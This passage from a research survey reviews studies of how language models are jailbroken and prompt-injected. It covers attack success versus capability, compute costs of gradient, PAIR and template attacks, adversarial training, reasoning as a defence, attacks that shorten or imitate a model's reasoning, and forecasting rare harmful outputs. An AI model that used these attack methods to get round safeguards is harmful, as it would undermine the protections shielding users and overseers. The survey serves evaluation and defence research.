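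An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its general ability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The success rate correlated more strongly with scores on the social science questions, such as those on psychology, than with scores on the science and engineering questions. Persuasion may therefore matter more than technical knowledge, although a correlation with multiple-choice scores is only indirect evidence of that.

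For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two models' abilities. It was high when the attacker was much more capable, fell steeply as the target caught up, and levelled off near zero when the target was far ahead. The typical curve was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and the gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. With equal scores the gap is zero, and the predicted success rate is 31%. With a gap of 1 it is 72%, and with a gap of −1 it is 7%. A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen 2.5 family also predicted the results on more capable commercial models that the researchers had left out of the fit.

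### Will human red teaming stop working?

Panfilov and colleagues used the typical curve to forecast how well a human attacker would do against future models. They represented the human by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The curve gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the human, 11% against one that scores 95%, and under 1% against one that scores 99%. They conclude that human red teaming will become less effective as models overtake humans.

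The forecast assumes that a person attacks as a language model with the same test score would, using one of those four methods and at most 25 attempts. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike their automated attackers, use what they learn from one request on the next. They also found that stronger methods shift the curve, letting an attacker succeed across a wider gap. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, so general ability is also an imperfect measure of defence.

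Later experiments show that general capability is also an imperfect measure of attacking ability. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker through specialised training. In the Red-TTT experiment, an attacker with only 7 billion parameters succeeded on 64% of requests to the far more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although with 120 attempts instead of 25. Panfilov and colleagues had said that their framework might not cover specially trained attackers.

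The 2025 competition, which used human attackers, found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. This result is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the competition tested prompt injections and the forecast was about jailbreaks.

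The comparison with GPT-Red suggests that people will probably lose ground to automated attackers at searching for failures in an already defined scenario. But the evidence does not support the conclusion that capable models will become safe from human attackers. People can invent new scenarios, and they can use attacking models as tools, in which case their own test scores no longer limit their success.

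### What a search can miss

A search that learns from success tends to repeat what has worked. When OpenAI trained attackers against a single defender, they often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied, because no single method worked on all of them. In one run with nine defenders, attacks found against one model often failed on the others. A hundred successful attacks of the same kind may therefore reveal only one weakness, and fixing it may leave others in place.

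Feedback also directs a search towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the search can miss real failures that the judge does not detect. All these searches look for failures that an attacker provokes, which is a different task from auditing a model for failures that occur without one.

As Kaur's example of a red-teaming campaign showed, finding no attacks is better evidence of safety when the same method reliably breaks unsafe models. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5-series model, so its low success rate on GPT-5.6 is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the weaknesses GPT-Red can find. It is much weaker evidence about other weaknesses, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Testing with an attacker that had no part in the training would provide better evidence about those weaknesses.

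Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. Before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. It planned to continue the search after release.

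## Experiments that vary the computation of attacker and defender

Two attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. A program that wraps a request in ready-made text does almost no computation before sending it. A gradient-based attack uses the model's parameters to work out which changes to the input would make a harmful answer more likely, and it may run the model on more than a hundred candidates before choosing one.

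Computer security avoids this problem by measuring a system's work factor, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it, assuming the attacker knows how the system works. Anyone can break most ciphers in principle by trying every key, so cryptographers judge a cipher by how much computation that would take. A language model's safeguards could likewise be useful without being perfect, if breaking them took more computation than the answer was worth to the attacker.

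### The cost of breaking ten open models

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters: a gradient-based attack, the rewriting method PAIR, and an attack that picks ready-made templates at random. They measured each attack's computation in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a processor performs. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a 250-token response from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations. At the average text lengths in the experiment, one gradient-based attempt required roughly 50 times as much computation on the tested model as one template attempt.

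Their main measure is the computation an attack needs to reach 50% success. The attack makes up to ten attempts on each request and stops at its first success. The researchers find the smallest number of attempts, k, within which the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests, then report the average number of operations spent per request within those k attempts. If the attack does not reach 50% success within ten attempts, they record the computation needed as infinite.

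The table gives this amount of computation in trillions of operations. The figures in brackets are the share of 200 HarmBench requests that succeeded within ten attempts.

| Model | Gradient-based | PAIR | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
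| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen 3 4B, extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

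On Qwen 2.5 7B, the template attack had a success rate of 94%, compared with 73% for the gradient-based attack. The difference in computation was much larger. The template attack reached 50% success with 22.8 trillion operations, while the gradient-based attack took 399.7 trillion, about 17.5 times as many. On the smallest Qwen model, both attacks succeeded on 99% of requests, but the gradient-based attack still used 2.4 times as much computation.

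The gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen 2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is well protected against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly protected against those that need little. Their way of counting exaggerates the contrast. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and takes about 15 times as much computation to run, so most of the 20-fold rise would have happened even if the attack had succeeded after the same number of attempts on both. The template figures also include the computation used by a judge model with 8 billion parameters that reads every response. Ten responses from the smallest model would take only about 3 trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion.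 This fixed amount hides much of the growth in the computation needed to run the tested model. The success rates within ten attempts support the conclusion more directly, because they do not depend on how computation is counted. From the smallest model to the largest, they fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient-based attack and only from 99% to 94% for the template attack.

None of these amounts of computation would deter a determined attacker. A full gradient-based run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

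### Training stage, safety training and type of harm

The four Tulu 3 models are the same model at successive stages of training. Training on example answers made it much harder to break. The next stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, undid part of the gain. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, the template attack needed half as much computation as it had after the training on example answers, and its success rate had risen from 50% to 90%. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case was not the safest. The pattern also appeared on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, but the two sets share some requests. The result covers only one family of models.

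Extra safety training of Qwen 3 4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and slightly increased the computation the template attack needed, but it raised the gradient-based attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based attacks produce odd strings of tokens.

Protection also varied with the kind of harm. On the safety-trained model, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on requests for harassment as on requests about cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attacker gained more per operation against this model than against the version without the extra training. The researchers think the training data may cover some kinds of harm much better than others. An average over all requests would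 hide this weakness, even though an attacker interested in cybercrime cares only about the computation needed for that category.

An attacker can save computation by running the gradient search on one model and using the result on another. Text tuned on the smallest Qwen model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests to the much larger Qwen 3 8B. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further computation on the small model did not help.

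The limit of ten attempts matters most for the entries marked "not reached". In the best-of-N experiment by Hughes and colleagues, many requests succeeded only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, so reaching 50% on these models could still take only a modest amount of computation. Adapting the attacks to particular defences, which Ehghaghi and colleagues did not do, would probably have reduced the computation needed. The count of operations also excludes the human effort of inventing the templates, which may be large for the first person but is close to zero for anyone who copies them.

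### Training a model on attacks

A developer can use more computation too. In adversarial training, the developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks and the correct responses to the training data, trains the model on them and repeats the process. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red is a large-scale example.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from using more computation. Most of the tests used classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if adding some text changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so the researchers didn't need a judge to score it. The task was also simple enough that they could compare models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They expressed each side's computation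 as a fraction of the computation used in the model's original training.

Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In a test on film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In the spam test, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. The attacker's computation had a much more regular effect than model size. The success rate rose smoothly as the attack ran longer, both before and after adversarial training.

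On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In the spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the original training computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of protection, but each round took more computation, so they used more in total. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

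The protection depended on how closely new attacks resembled those in training. Models trained against the gradient-based attack also resisted a weaker search method. Large models stayed fairly well protected when the added text came slightly before the end of the input instead of at the end, but no model was reliably protected when it came at the beginning. Training against random text, the weakest attack, gave small models some protection against the gradient-based attack and large models less. A developer who trains a large model only on failures found by random variation may therefore gain little protection against an attacker with a better search method.

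To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed per input to keep a 2% success rate as the developer did more adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie along a line for each model, which corresponds to

attack computation = constant × (defence computation)^s

where s is the slope. If s were 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double too. For every model they studied, s was below 1. With s = 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much would force an attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their computation, the attacker gains.

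Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That conclusion extends the trend far beyond the sizes tested, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* presents it as conditional. The slopes were worse for the defender against kinds of attack that were not in the training data, as is usual after release.

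A slope compares growth rates, not the total computation each side uses. The developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacks in this experiment had to start again for each input. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests can also avoid repeating the computation for each one. The results come mainly from classifiers, so they are directly relevant to the filters that many services place around a model, but are weaker evidence about a model that writes its own answers. In a smaller test with harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 models, which had already had safety training, larger models were consistently harder to break.

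### Reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training requires the developer to guess which attacks will come. With a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, the developer can also use computation to let the model reason for longer on every request, which requires no knowledge of the attack.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. They varied how long the models reasoned and, in most of the tests, how much computation the attacker could use. They did no adversarial training for the tasks.

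Many of the tasks were artificial so that it would be clear whether an attack had succeeded. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. In a more realistic task, the model answered a question from a web page containing planted instructions.

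More examples, attempts or planted instructions generally made the attacks more successful. But for a fixed level of attacker effort, longer reasoning usually pushed the success rate towards zero. In some tests, the success rate first rose and then fell as reasoning lengthened. The researchers think this happened because a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instruction, for instance to multiply the answer by seven.

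The score on a test that applied a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests also improved almost steadily with longer reasoning. The score averages the worst tenth of responses to each request, so it approximates performance against an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best.

A rate near zero in this test, as in any other, is weak evidence against rare failures that thousands of attempts might find. The protection looked weaker in an experiment with human attackers. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful attacks at each. The researchers then tried the attacks from each level on the other levels.

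| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the work compared with the lowest. If the attempts had been independent, the averages would mean that the probability of success on a single attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

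### Where more reasoning did not help

The most important exception occurred when the attacking model could freely reword a harmful request. It then succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, typically starting by removing any sign of harmful intent. The reworded question often asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses, and answering it might not break OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the automated judge and the model's policy, and do not count it as a failure of robustness.

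That explanation is reasonable, but the risk remains because an answer that complies with the policy can still help an attacker. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't determine what the rule should allow. The researchers similarly distinguish writing a law from judging cases under it, and their experiments concern only the judging.

Images were another exception. An experimental version of o1 that could process pictures had to identify objects in images that attackers had subtly altered. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attacks' success rate was 46% at first and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

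In the third exception, the attacker could insert numerical values directly into the model's internal representation of the input, which users of an online service cannot do. The attack soon succeeded almost every time if the values could be any size. Longer reasoning helped the model resist when their size was limited, though an attacker who could insert enough values still did well.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off or forcing it to continue. As the reasoning got longer, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60%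 to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen 3 8B, for example, refused about 70% throughout.

Both studies found that reasoning helps when the model has an explicit instruction to follow. In the prompt injection and extraction tests, more reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice that the attacker's text conflicted with its instruction. Harmful requests, by contrast, often require the model to judge an unclear boundary. Wu and colleagues used fixed test sets, so their experiment does not show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapted to the longer reasoning.

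### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If longer reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to shorten that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found an input that did this and called it a "think less" attack. It was effective against o1-mini and much less so against o1-preview. A service can watch for this attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

An attacker can also try to make the reasoning long and useless. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% for that level than when its length was median. In these long cases, the model often seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. The extra length may not have caused the failures, because a confusing input could produce both. Still, the comparison shows that average reasoning length is a poor guide to the safety of a particular response.

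Visible reasoning creates a further risk, since a model may write harmful information in its intermediate steps and then refuse in its final answer. Wu and colleagues explain why length makes this worse. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability q of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is then at least

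1 − (1 − q)^L.

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. When the researchers scored the reasoning text itself, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. In the prompt injection test, one model's reasoning was free of the attacker's instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% at 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can take them from the reasoning. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to act, so a mention of the planted instruction in the reasoning may do no harm unless the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such tools, one model avoided an unsafe action in 100% of cases when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when the limit was 8,000. Hiding the reasoning from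 users does not prevent unsafe actions, and users can sometimes extract the hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants did so with both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Attackers can also write text that imitates a model's own reasoning, so that the model treats it as its own earlier conclusion. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, planted such text in material read by agents built on current open-weight models. In a simulated computer network, the attacks achieved their goals up to 50% of the time, while ordinary instructions with the same goals never succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted most direct attacks of this general kind after training against GPT-Red, so developers can apparently reduce this weakness. Removing the markers that separate reasoning from other text was not a reliable defence.

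### When a model is already robust

McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation for why reasoning fails on altered images. A model can apply a safety instruction only to an input it can interpret. If an attack changes a picture of a bird so that the model identifies it as a swimmer, further reasoning starts from the wrong description. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) holds that extra computation helps more when the components of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training increases that resemblance, so models that are already robust should benefit most from extra computation.

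The researchers tested three related models that describe images, one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. A gradient-based attack repeatedly adjusted an image to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, for instance that a football was a cube. The researchers increased the computation simply by repeating an instruction that contradicted the wrong answer. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed when it could make large changes to the image.

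| Adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The instruction multiplied the attacker's work by at most 2.5 for the heavily trained model and by about 1.2 for the untrained one, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the gain came from giving the instruction once. Repeating it five times instead of once raised the heavily trained model's average from 50.8 to 63.2 steps, each with a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prior robustness makes an instruction effective than that it makes additional computation effective.

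When the attack could make only small changes, the lightly trained model also benefited, and the average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. This fits the hypothesis, because small changes leave an image closer to ordinary training images. The attack never broke the heavily trained model within 100 steps.

A second test compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning, using 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the untrained model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains met the study's strict standard for statistical significance. The three gains differ by only a few percentage points, so they are weak evidence that one model benefits more than another. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points and half a point, so size alone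 does not bring the benefit.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy on altered images substantially only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. Some versions with the strongest adversarial training gained less from reasoning, and the researchers suggest that the training had already captured most of the possible improvement. Adversarial training may therefore make reasoning more useful only up to a point, beyond which the two defences substitute for each other.

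The hypothesis plausibly explains the failures with images and with values inserted into the model. It does not cover harmful requests reworded in plain language, which a model can interpret without difficulty. All tests of the hypothesis involved images, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts how reasoning affects text jailbreaks.

### Does reasoning change the decision?

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cast doubt on how much a model deliberates when deciding whether to refuse. They studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether the model would eventually refuse. After adjusting for the different numbers of refusals and answers, the classifier's accuracy was 76% to 88%, depending on the model.

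Many requests are clearly harmless or harmful from the start, so predictability alone would not show that the reasoning was useless. The researchers therefore also cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight final answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, and the remaining 80% rarely changed the outcome. Passages that seemed to favor the opposite decision usually had little effect on the final answer.

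They then compared each model with its reasoning turned on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome either way. No model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, and gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point did not help either. In a test containing only harmful requests, a general increase in refusals could look like better judgement.

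These findings fit the flat results that Wu and colleagues obtained for harmful requests, and they do not contradict the gains against prompt injections, where the model has a definite rule to check. Ri and colleagues did not search for jailbreaks, and their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may use their reasoning differently.

The evidence from stronger models is more favourable but less direct. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than comparison models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so this comparison cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the computation spent on each answer.

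### Comparing the two budgets

Several of these experiments vary the computation of both attacker and defender, and those by Zaremba and colleagues are the broadest. In general, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort and less often when the model reasoned longer. On most tasks with clear rules, enough reasoning brought the success rate of text attacks close to zero, but an attacker who could insert enough values directly into the model still often succeeded. For freely reworded harmful requests, additional reasoning barely lowered the success rate.

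None of the experiments shows how much reasoning a defender needs to offset a given amount of an attacker's computation. Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in examples, attempts or optimisation steps, which don't share a unit with the defender's reasoning. Howe and colleagues measured both sides in operations, but their defender used the computation for training rather than reasoning. McDonald and colleagues counted the attacker's steps and the defender's repeated instructions.

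Extra reasoning could be expensive for a service even if a small amount forces an attacker to use much more computation, because the service must add it to every response unless it can recognise attackers. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack and the developer adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning to every response. The service generates an average of 10 million additional tokens for each attack it receives. If the change halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts. Each attempt may also cost the attacker more, since many services charge for reasoning tokens, but that increase is much smaller than the developer's total cost.

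The longer reasoning may be worth paying for anyway if it also improves ordinary answers, as it often does in mathematics and programming. A developer could also save money by using it only for sensitive topics or actions with serious consequences. This works well when the risk is visible in advance, as when an agent is about to send money, but less well when a request has been reworded to show no sign of harmful intent, because the service may not recognise that it needs more scrutiny.

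## Estimates of rare failures in ordinary use

Some failures occur without an attacker. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), people query language models billions of times a day. If a model responded harmfully to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries would find no harmful responses 99.9% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful responses.

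A failure rate of one in a million may mean that one query in a million produces a failure every time, or that every query produces a failure one time in a million. A test with one response per query cannot distinguish between the two. In the first case, a developer can look for the dangerous query and train the model to handle it, but in the second, no query is more dangerous than the rest.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

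*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model handled safely in a test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. These values show which queries came closest to failure even if none failed. The paper forecasts what will happen with queries outside the test, whereas SABER forecasts the effect of more attempts at the requests in it.

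Most of the risk usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). A developer who expects a million queries needs Q(1,000,000), but the test is too small to measure it directly.

To estimate it, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume the pattern called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along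 a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line becomes a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. For example, suppose that Q(100) is 1 in 100 million and Q(1,000) is 1 in a million. In base 10, the left side falls from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. It would be about 4.5 at 10,000 queries, 3.4 at 100,000 and 2.5 at a million. The riskiest query in a million would then fail about once in 340 responses, although nothing in the original test failed more than about once in a million.

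Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three risks. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries that regularly produce the behaviour, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each query. It uses the same formula as a series of attempts with different chances of success, treating each query as one attempt.

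The aggregate risk can be high even when the other two are low. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, no single query would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure would be over 99%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The queries imitated attackers who did not adapt to the model's responses. For two Claude models and their base models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

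The researchers chose one harmful answer for each substance and calculated the model's probability of writing exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling would have required too much computation. The method understates the probability of a harmful answer because the model could give the same information in other words.

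The second group of tests involved no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to adapt a model to a purpose such as sales or medical advice. The researchers measured how likely the tested model was, under each system prompt, to choose the undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

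They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all test queries instead of only the riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, frequency (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
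| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Undesirable choices, worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Undesirable choices, frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal method was especially inaccurate on frequency because a moderate underestimate of the highest probabilities causes an enormous underestimate of how many queries have probabilities above a threshold.

The worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude suggests that the other 28% of forecasts were very poor. If 72% of the errors were no larger than one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. A developer using a single forecast would not know whether it was one of the poor ones.

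The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the extreme-value method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a response as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Sampled responses are closer to what a real user would see, although a response can contain a key term and still give incorrect instructions. The test covered only 10,000 queries, and only substances for which none of the first 100 queries succeeded more than half the time.

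All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that people find new uses for a model and that attackers adjust to it. If a new group of users starts asking about a topic the test didn't cover, the ten highest scores provide no information about it.

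The forecasts also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but they could not check this, and a line fitted to ten points can be very inaccurate when extended that far. Biroli's finding that exponents drift as attempts increase is another reason for caution.

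### Probabilities too small to sample

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a one-in-a-million probability by plain sampling takes several million responses. Statisticians in other fields reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw samples from an altered process in which the rare event is common, then weight each sample to correct for the change. If a response that shows the failure has probability p under the original model and q under the altered one, it counts as p/q of a failure.

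Suppose that 100 of 500 responses from an altered model are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred responses from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem in which all the randomness came from the input. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models with one, two or four layers and asked how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

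Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the target token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's internal state on each of n ordinary inputs into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part to create n² artificial states. Its estimate was the share of these states that would produce the token, so it didn't need to find an input that did. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches outperformed plain sampling.

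Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that do not need an example of the failure. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating its probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. A language model might have failures that are similarly hard to find.

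*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in this comparison. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a 1 in a billion chance can be split into nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. A developer who worries more about underestimates than false alarms might still prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, because it tends to overestimate.

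Later work estimated the probability of whole responses instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal state to weaken its refusals and used the altered model for importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change its probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one query is of little use for predicting the risk from its paraphrases. They therefore combined their estimates with extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries, as Jones and colleagues had done.

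Angell and colleagues also measured how much testing misses when it samples only one response per query. They sent 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses per query at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automated judge scored the responses, and with 10,000 per query, even a tiny false-alarm rate could account for part of the increase.

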